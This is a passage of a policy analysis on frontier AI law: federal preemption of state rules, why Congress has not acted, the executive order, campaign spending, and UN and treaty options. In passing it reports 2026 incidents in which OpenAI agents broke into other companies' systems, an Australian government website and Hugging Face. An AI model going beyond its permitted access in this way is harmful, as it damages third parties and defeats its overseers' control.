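Trahan's version would solve this problem if it keeps the same size thresholds, since an Illinois audit is clearly more protective than none. Company A's case is harder because the result may depend on how a court compares the two laws. As a whole, the federal law looks stricter because it adds an IVO to the annual audit. But if the court compared them duty by duty, Illinois might keep any part of its audit that the federal audit leaves out. The Under Secretary could publish a list of the state duties that still apply, so that companies would not have to find out through lawsuits.

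### The argument for one national rule

Supporters of a federal maximum treat frontier AI as a single national market. Obernolte and Trahan wrote that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50". That is true, and it raises a question of democracy as well as convenience. If California alone adopted a strict rule on training, people in Ohio would live with the results without being able to vote for California's legislature.

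Supporters also say that companies face conflicting duties. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example given by panelist Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Some online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they may collect to do so. Those duties do conflict, but they have little to do with frontier safety, where a company can usually comply with several state laws by following the strictest.

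The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what three similar laws on catastrophic risk would cost. The cost argument would be stronger if ten states each required a separate audit. Congress might then find it harder to act. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets".

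The strongest premise is that security is a federal matter. Bullock argues that the federal government has far more expertise than any state and is the only body that can realistically manage high-stakes national security work. The Department of Commerce could also write detailed rules for auditors, which Illinois is poorly placed to do for companies based in California.

But this is a reason to pass a federal law, and overriding state law requires a further reason. Supporters of an override would have to show that state duties interfere with the federal law, for example by making a developer publish security details that federal officials want kept secret. At the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that ordinary preemption already resolves such direct conflicts. A strong federal law could therefore set a common standard without a broad ban on state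 rules.

### The argument for leaving states free

Opponents of making federal law a maximum that states can't exceed point out that states kept passing AI laws in 2026, while Congress has still passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI. They argue that states shouldn't give up existing protections for a promise of future federal ones. The 2025 moratorium would have required states to do that, whereas the FRONTIER Act at least includes federal duties in the same statute that overrides state law.

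Opponents also fear that a weak federal law would freeze protection at its present level. Bullock worries less about losing the three existing laws than about losing the ones states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks become harder to deny. Fiefia said of the three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Federal officials could keep protection up to date by issuing new rules, but they might choose not to. Bullock points out that the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. If his department never licensed an IVO, developers' safeguards would receive no federal assessment, and a federal maximum could stop states from requiring an assessment themselves. Congress could avoid this by overriding each state duty only once the matching federal duty is in force.

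The last premise is that state experiments improve later federal law, and the bills support it. Bullock found that the June draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organizations, and the results could show whether the federal plan for them is workable.

Comparing the three state laws can't show much about which approach works best, because they are nearly identical. The main difference is the annual audit in Illinois, and a federal maximum that took effect in 2027 would cancel it before the first auditor had reported. Keeping the state laws for now adds little burden for developers, so a federal minimum looks better until the federal duties have been shown to work.

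Companies that wanted preemption would also have less reason to support a bill that sets only a federal minimum, because they would take on federal duties and still have to follow every stricter state law.

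## Why Congress has not passed a frontier AI law

The dispute over state law has split members of Congress who otherwise want a federal law, but it is one of several obstacles. Senate rules let a minority block most bills, several committees claim jurisdiction over AI, and the president dislikes mandatory rules. AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on elections. Members also worry about losing to China and disagree about which dangers matter most. The November 2026 midterm elections removed some but not all of these obstacles.

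### The path of a bill

After a member introduces a bill, it goes to one or more committees, which can hold hearings, amend it and vote to send it on. Most bills never leave committee. In the House, the majority party decides which of the remaining bills get a vote, and a bill passes with a simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster, which means prolonging debate to prevent a final vote, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text. If the president vetoes it, two-thirds of those voting in each chamber can override the veto.

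The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats won 56 Senate seats, including those of independents such as Bernie Sanders who sit with them, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Three House races were still open on 2 December, according to Skinner's *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (2026). Minnesota expects to certify a recount on 8 December, and Louisiana holds two runoffs on 12 December. Democrats will therefore have between 259 and 262 of the 435 House seats.

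| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259–262 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259–262 | 28–31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Approve a treaty in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The last column assumes that every Democrat votes yes. Absences make it easier to override a veto or approve a treaty, because two-thirds of 90 senators is only 60. They don't make it easier to end a filibuster, which takes 60 votes regardless of how many senators are present.

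President Trump's position matters more than any of the vote counts. Democrats need four of the 44 Republican senators and no House Republicans to pass a bill he is willing to sign, but 11 Republican senators and about one in six House Republicans to override a veto. They could abolish the filibuster by a simple majority, but that would help only with bills Trump would sign, and those could probably attract four Republican senators anyway.

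Budget bills can avoid the filibuster because the Senate can pass them by a simple majority. However, Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws dealt with this rule by tying the moratorium to broadband money. A security standard or an audit requirement would be much harder to present as a budget measure. Budget bills also need the president's signature.

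The president negotiates a treaty, two-thirds of the senators present must consent to it, and the president then decides whether to ratify it. The House doesn't vote on the treaty, but it does vote on any law needed to carry it out. Congress can't bring the United States into a treaty the president opposes, because there is no equivalent of a veto override. Presidents also make some international agreements on their own authority or with the approval of ordinary majorities in both chambers. An AI agreement made in either of these ways would not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

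Every bill still pending when the current Congress ends will lapse, including the FRONTIER Act, S. 2938 and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and start over in committee. Treaties that the Senate has received, however, stay before it from one Congress to the next.

### Party leaders and committees

For the past two years, Republicans have decided what each chamber votes on. In a letter dated 10 August, House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In September, 107 House Democrats asked him to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). Democrats could do little except ask, because forcing a House vote takes a petition signed by 218 members, and they held only about 214 seats and had not agreed on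 a bill.

This obstacle disappears in January, when Democrats take over both chambers, but it was never a full explanation. In 2023 and 2024, Democrats controlled the Senate and the Biden administration was asking for AI legislation. Democratic senators formed a working group and brought in technology executives, but no law on frontier models followed. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Republicans held the House in those years, which would have made any law difficult. Members also had mostly forecasts to go on, because AI agents had not yet broken into other companies.

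A smaller problem is that responsibility for AI is split among several committees, and each chair can delay a bill or insist on changing it. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, while the House version of the superintelligence ban went to Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate version to Commerce, Science and Transportation, according to The Standard. A House Judiciary subcommittee with artificial intelligence in its name held the hearing recorded in the committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026). Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to chair the House Science Committee, lists AI among her priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*.

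Hickenlooper wants a select committee, a special panel that would handle AI in one place. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland proposed a joint committee of both chambers. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), an article from the think tank Center for American Progress about AI that automates AI research, proposed the same. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes the idea and said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming Democratic House chairs are also lobbying against a panel, to protect their own jurisdictions. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, had not ruled one out. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, and Schumer has not taken a public position on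 the idea.

A select committee would help members learn about a technical subject, but it would take months to staff. Many such panels also cannot send bills to the floor, so the existing committees would still have to act. Overlapping committees did not stop Congress from passing the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, a large law on chip manufacturing and research. When party leaders want a bill badly enough, they can usually settle which committee handles what.

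Who chairs the committees may matter more than how many committees there are. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* describes a letter from more than 50 groups that want chairs who support binding rules, refuse money from the technology industry's political committees and reject preemption of stronger state laws. Preemption is the main thing Republicans have wanted from an AI bill, so a chair who rules it out has less to offer the four Republican senators whose votes a bill needs.

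### What the president will accept

The administration's main policy on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. The order then sets up a review in three steps:

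- Agencies develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building is covered.
- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

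The second and third steps are voluntary, and officials who find a serious flaw have no power under the order to delay the model's release. The review also focuses on cyber capabilities, so it might not cover a model that is unremarkable at hacking but could help someone design a biological virus.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This is narrower than The Standard's report that the order rules out mandatory licensing. An agency can't use the section as a basis for demanding licences, but Congress can still require them by law, and a later president could replace the order.

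Trump had planned to sign a more demanding version of the order in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that companies had argued a longer review period would slow their releases.

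Trump became more publicly hostile to AI regulation after the summer's break-ins. In September he called fears about AI a hoax, according to Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members*. At the United Nations later that month, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and claimed the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", Roll Call reports.

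These statements make it very unlikely that he would sign a licensing law or a ban, but they don't commit him to vetoing every AI bill. A week after the UN speech he signed the White House Accord, and his administration has asked Congress for a national standard that overrides state law. Its export controls on two Anthropic models also suggest that it is willing to limit particular models. The most likely law in this Congress is therefore one that requires reporting or audits and gives the president some of the preemption he wants. Lori Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act moves away from that compromise because it would override only weaker state laws.

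### Campaign money and lobbying

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future, which favours light federal rules, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, investor Marc Andreessen and others. Public First, which favours stricter rules, started a few months later to oppose it. Its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

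| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending in the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners, in the first count after the election | 41 | 10 |

These figures come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit. Public First reported its own total. Using federal election records, Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. He put spending on Bores alone at $21.3 million, slightly less than the $23 million in the table. Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary for a House seat in Manhattan.

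The win rates are weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won without it. Both networks also withdrew from the hardest races once voters had turned against the industry. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The losing side in the Bores race, the usual example of the industry's power, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future did. Leading the Future also spent more than $4.1 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, whose defeat was among the most surprising for Republicans that year. Candidates the network supports don't always adopt its views. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

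Individual donors gave larger sums, mostly to Republicans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) puts contributions by Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million and those by Brockman and his wife at $50 million. These donors have many interests besides frontier safety rules, so not all of this money can be counted as spending against a safety law.

Money still helps opponents more than supporters, because opponents need to block a bill at only one of several stages. Suppose a bill must get past a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, and has a 70 per cent chance at each stage. Its overall chance is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. A lobbying campaign that cuts the chance at one stage from 70 to 35 per cent halves the total to 12 per cent. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made a similar point after the election, saying that AI regulation "cannot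 pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

Campaign money can't explain why Congress failed to act in 2023 and 2024, before either network existed. The best evidence of industry influence is that executives reportedly got the June executive order weakened by objecting directly to the White House. That kind of access will matter at least as much as advertising in 2027. The threat of hostile advertising has probably weakened. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters".

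### What voters were angry about

Voters were unhappy with the industry. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a "major" factor. Many politicians now cite the combined 56 per cent, but news organisations describe the issue differently. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that the answers were about data centres, while The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that they were about AI and data centres together.

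Neither version measures support for rules on frontier models. A voter could have answered "crucial" because their electricity bill had doubled or because they feared losing control of superintelligence. The same poll found that 76 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community and that two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good. The second result suggests a broader unease but doesn't show whether people want audits, licences, a ban or help for workers who lose their jobs.

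Voters in ten states also considered 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres and sided against the industry on all but one, according to a tally cited by The Free Press Journal. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Even so, Nazzaro and Frazin rank the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy above data centres among voters' concerns.

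Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records favourable to the AI industry. However, Republicans on average lean towards the industry on data centres, so any group of defeated Republicans would probably include many such members. A better test would compare the defeated Republicans with those who kept similarly competitive seats.

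Members can respond to this anger without passing a frontier AI law, and none of the frontier safety bills would lower electricity costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting rules and protect households from electricity costs caused by data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. That is more than enough votes to end a filibuster or override a veto. The bill has not yet passed, and some senators may have cared mainly about permits, but the vote suggests that Congress can find a large majority for an AI-related bill that addresses electricity costs.

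### China and the choice of danger

Johnson's and Trump's warnings about losing to China are a serious objection to a long pause, but a poor one to a law requiring companies to report accidents within 72 hours, because writing a report doesn't noticeably slow research. Fear of China also makes some laws easier to pass. Lau and colleagues report that Johnson and Jeffries both support adding restrictions on chip exports to this year's defence bill. The fear therefore helps explain why Congress hasn't adopted a pause or a licensing requirement, but not why it hasn't adopted milder duties such as accident reporting.

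Disagreement about what the danger is also affects the mild bills. At a House roundtable on AI described on Rep. Min's website, one concern was that a model's moral judgments could keep military forces from taking lethal action. Representative Yassamin Ansari worried about the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran and about AI's energy use. These concerns call for very different laws, and none has much to do with a model escaping from a laboratory.

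Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1, for AI sceptics, to 5, for AI boosters, and found similar averages for Republicans and Democrats on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Party predicted a member's view only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Members of the same party can still differ widely. Among Democrats, Ansari wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda from the first day, while Senator Mark Warner has proposed government-led testing of models and a fund to retrain workers.

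Party leaders could combine several of these ideas in one large bill, but that can lose votes as well as win them. Suppose 38 senators oppose an audit requirement, 39 oppose a fund for displaced workers, and 30 of them oppose both. Each proposal could get past a filibuster on its own, with 62 and 61 votes. But 47 senators oppose at least one of the two, and if they all vote against a combined bill, it gets only 53 votes. To reach the 60 it needs, at least seven of the 17 senators who oppose just one part would have to accept that part to get the other.

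AI also competes with other subjects for Congress's time. Democrats plan to start with Medicaid, health-insurance tax credits and investigations of the administration. Jeffries named affordability, healthcare and immigration as issues on which a failure to act would anger voters, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. Schumer's office, however, promises to make AI a top priority in January.

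### What could move in 2027

More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Lau and colleagues report that it will help write bills and respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, drawing on members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. A caucus has no power to advance a bill, but this one could give Republicans a way to support safety rules without endorsing the Democrats' whole programme.

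In the Senate, Cruz opposes a select committee but hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. A bill on that subject would survive a filibuster if he, three other Republicans and every Democrat supported it. In the House, the obvious starting point is the FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Trahan can probably pass her revised version there without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, because Democrats can lose at least 41 of their own members and still have 218 votes. But she would need Republican votes in the Senate, and those would be harder to win without Obernolte.

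The new House will also have more members who know AI policy. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's, both won seats with help from Public First. Wiener wants independently verified safety standards, fines for violating them and protection for whistleblowers.

Sponsors could also attach a frontier AI measure to a bill that Congress almost has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. A senator who would filibuster an AI bill may hesitate to hold up military pay, and a president may hesitate to veto the defence bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill for 2021, but Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. The defence bill for 2025 contained the policy on keeping people in control of nuclear launches. But the chairs who negotiate the final text can remove anything that threatens agreement,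 so a short provision on security or incident reporting would have a better chance than the whole FRONTIER Act.

The current negotiations over the 2027 defence bill concentrate on chip exports, so the first good opportunity for frontier rules is probably the next defence bill, in late 2027. Opponents of regulation can also try to add provisions to these bills. In November 2025, Rep. Matsui's office (2025) published a letter opposing the inclusion of a moratorium on state AI laws in that year's defence bill. The moratorium did not become law, but its supporters could try again, and Democrats who want a defence bill to include safety rules may have to accept some preemption of state laws in return.

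## What the United Nations has done and what it can require

An American law would apply to foreign developers only when they did business in the United States, so some governments want rules that apply everywhere. The United Nations is the obvious place to negotiate them because nearly every country is a member. It has adopted resolutions on AI, set up a panel of scientists and held summits, but none of these places obligations on frontier developers. Whether the UN could impose any depends on which of its bodies acts and which states agree.

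### What makes an international rule binding

An international rule is binding if a state that breaks it violates international law. The violation may still go unpunished, because there is no world police force and the International Court of Justice can hear disputes only between states that have accepted its authority.

These rules rarely apply to companies directly. A treaty might oblige the United States to make developers report a model's escape within 72 hours. The United States would then need its own law to impose that duty on OpenAI.

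| Instrument | Who must agree | Which states it binds | What it could mean for an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of the states voting, or two-thirds on important questions | None, except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs | A request, for example to let outsiders test its models |
| Security Council resolution | Nine of the 15 members, with no veto | Every UN member, if the Council makes a binding decision | A legal duty or an asset freeze, which governments carry out |
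| Treaty | Each state that joins | Only the states that join | Any duty the parties choose, from incident reports to a ban, through national law |
| Framework convention with protocols | Each state that joins the convention, and again for each protocol | Only the states that join each text | General duties at first and detailed limits later |

A General Assembly resolution saying that developers must let outsiders test their models would be only a recommendation. Even if it passed 190 to 3, no government would have to enforce it. But a recommendation can lead to a treaty. The Assembly adopted principles for outer space in 1963, and states put much of that text into a treaty in 1967. It adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but the two main treaties based on it did not take effect until 1976.

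The Security Council has much more power. UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions, and it can order sanctions once it finds a threat to international peace. However, each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution by voting against it.

The closest precedent for an AI rule is the Council's Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could oblige every state to collect incident reports from AI developers. The Council also lists people and organisations whose assets all members must freeze, so in principle it could list an AI company. But the United States could veto a measure against OpenAI, and China could veto one against the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

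A treaty avoids the Security Council veto but doesn't bind states that stay out. If 150 countries agreed to require licenses for frontier models and China did not, Chinese developers would have no new duties at home.

Negotiators who can't settle the details can start with a framework convention, which sets general duties, and add stricter protocols later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required little more than research and cooperation. Two years later the Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals that destroy ozone. Its parties can tighten those limits by a two-thirds vote, which also binds the parties that voted no.

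An AI convention could begin by requiring incident reports. A first protocol could then require tests for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the parties could vote to lower that threshold as training became more efficient. But a state can join the convention and refuse the protocols. The United States joined the 1992 climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which limited emissions.

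### The case for acting through the UN

Supporters of UN rules argue that AI can harm people in other countries, that one country with lax rules can undermine the rest, and that states without AI companies face risks they can't control.

The incidents of 2026 show that AI can cause harm across borders. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Australia could not have prevented this by regulating Australian developers. The incident is therefore a reason for international rules, but not necessarily for UN rules, because Australia could seek an agreement with the United States alone.

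The claim about lax countries is only partly right. Suppose ten countries each have one frontier developer. Each developer has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a serious accident abroad under strict rules, and a 10 per cent chance under lax rules. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is as follows.

| Rules | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| All ten countries strict | 9.6% |
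| Nine strict, one lax | 17.8% |
| All ten lax | 65.1% |

If one of ten countries is lax, the risk is nearly double what it would be if all ten were strict, but the other nine still get most of the benefit of their rules. If all their developers moved to the lax country, they would lose that benefit and the risk would return to 65 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how easily developers can move and whether they can still sell to the countries they leave.

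Countries without AI companies are also poorly prepared for accidents. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to a UN official in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Tests in English may not help them much either. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, says models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles (UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*).

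Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, says small states often have no influence over rules that affect them. She wants an AI laboratory to pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and she wants her government to be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency. Barbados could demand both when it buys AI services, but a developer could easily give up a market of about 300,000 people. Refusing the same demands from 100 countries would be much harder.

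### What the General Assembly has set up

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. In March, the United States led a resolution encouraging safe and trustworthy AI. In July, China led one on helping poorer countries develop and use the technology. Neither resolution imposed legal duties on developers.

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which states promised to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The UN Secretary-General later called it "the first universal agreement on AI governance" (Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*). The Compact is a political agreement. States adopted it as part of an Assembly resolution and did not ratify it as a treaty.

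That same month, an advisory body of 39 experts that António Guterres had set up published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which made seven recommendations, including the panel, the dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and an AI office within the UN. The experts considered an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but preferred to begin with lighter institutions that could adapt as knowledge of the risks improved. They thought a stronger institution might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated. Supporters of an agency can now argue that the break-ins of 2026 meet that condition.

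The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. In February 2026, Guterres announced the appointment of the panel's 40 experts (Guterres (2026), in *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). They assess existing research and are not allowed to prescribe policies.

In June the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users" (UNRIC, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, 2026). Its preliminary report, released in July, also presented evidence of human rights violations and harm to children and women (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026).

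On 21 September the panel published a brief on AI agents that described the attack on Hugging Face. The brief came two months after the attack, which is quick for a UN body. But OpenAI and the outside investigators had already published, in August, the main facts that the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) cites from the brief. The panel has no power to demand a company's records, so it learns about such incidents largely from what others choose to publish.

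The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres told delegates that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" without a plan or consent (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He announced a pledge on child safety, a training network, a fund and an initiative on AI's environmental effects, none of which regulates frontier models. The meeting did widen participation. Guterres said that 111 of the countries present had never joined a discussion on AI, presumably meaning dedicated international talks, since every UN member could take part in the 2024 resolutions.

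### The Security Council and the positions of states

The Security Council discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. France convened another meeting on 23 September 2026, which was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The meeting was a briefing, so it created no new duties.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that the Council work towards common standards for testing models, better evaluation systems and narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)). The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits making these weapons by any method, so such a ban would add little by itself compared with an agreement requiring developers to test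 whether their models could help make biological weapons.

The United States opposed any UN authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" and that rapid progress was no reason to pause development (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). He took the same position at the Council a year earlier. The United States does accept some international work, since Kratsios wants countries to share best practices and build their own expertise.

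China wants the UN to lead. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said in May that China supports the UN "in playing its central role" (ECNS's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* (2026)). In September he asked for a global system with technical standards and emergency measures, based on consensus, which would let China block any rule it disliked. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony". China also plans its own World AI Cooperation Organization alongside the UN process, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай проведе брифинг в ООН по Световната конференция за ИИ* (2026).

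Two days before the Council met, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 22 leaders endorsed at its launch. It calls for mandatory testing by companies before release and for governments to share incident reports. It also asks UN members to explore creating a new institution to set standards and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first endorsers. China's absence makes its support for the UN less convincing, because the Call asks for much of what Fu requested at the Council.

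The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, endorsed the Call's statement that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026)). The EU has an interest in global rules because European developers already have to comply with the AI Act. Similar duties elsewhere would add little to their costs and would reduce their competitors' advantage. But the EU has no vote in the General Assembly and acts there through its member states.

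Developing countries want protection from AI and a larger share of its benefits. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa endorsed the Call. China appeals to the wish for access; Fu told the Council that AI "should not become rich countries' and rich people's game". These aims can conflict, because a rule that delayed cheap models would also delay their use in clinics and schools. Funding for local testing would reduce the conflict by letting each country judge which models are safe enough.

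### Objections to UN rules

The UN may be too slow to keep up with AI. The Stimson Center, a think tank, wrote after the Council's 2025 debate that AI technologies "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form". States began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 and extended the talks to 2028 shortly before the Bridgetown summit, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

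Some advocates of strict regulation share this worry. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, says a global agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. He wants governments to enforce existing EU law and laws against hacking now (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, wants every country to license developers immediately (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). States could adopt either proposal while negotiating a global agreement, and negotiators could copy national laws that had already been tested. The UN's slowness is therefore a stronger reason to act before an agreement is reached than to put off negotiating one.

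The United States can veto any binding Security Council resolution, so none can pass while it holds its present position. The Stimson Center points to Article 109 of the UN Charter, which allows a conference to reconsider the veto. But all five permanent members must ratify any change to the Charter, so each could block the loss of its own veto. Even without the veto, the Council would need the American government to enforce a rule against American companies. A treaty would not be subject to the veto, but it would do little about frontier models without the United States and China.

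Kratsios objected on grounds of expertise, telling the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." This objection, like the same objection to national regulators, applies more to detailed security standards than to a duty to report incidents. The UN could rely on national bodies such as the British and Japanese AI safety institutes for technical work, but many countries would then have to trust other countries' tests.

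Authoritarian governments might also use UN rules to suppress dissent. Fu asked technology companies to "counter the dissemination of misinformation and hate speech", and a government could use such a duty to silence critics by calling their statements misinformation. Human rights groups raised a similar objection to the UN cybercrime convention, which Russia proposed and the Assembly adopted in 2024. They warned that governments could use its rules on sharing electronic evidence to pursue journalists and dissidents. Negotiators could reduce this danger by limiting an AI treaty to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and leaving out rules on what models may output.

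### Agreements outside the UN

States have already negotiated one treaty on AI through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use them or companies use them on an authority's behalf. For other uses of AI by companies, each party may either apply the convention's duties or address the risks in another way.

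The convention does little to regulate frontier development. It does not cover national defence, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's July tests might meet that condition because the agents obtained private data, but only states that ratify the convention have to apply it. The United States signed it in 2024, but signing alone doesn't create that duty. China did not take part in the negotiations.

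The Paris Call for AI Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, is much closer to the subject but has no legal force. Its signatories include governments and companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the main commitments:

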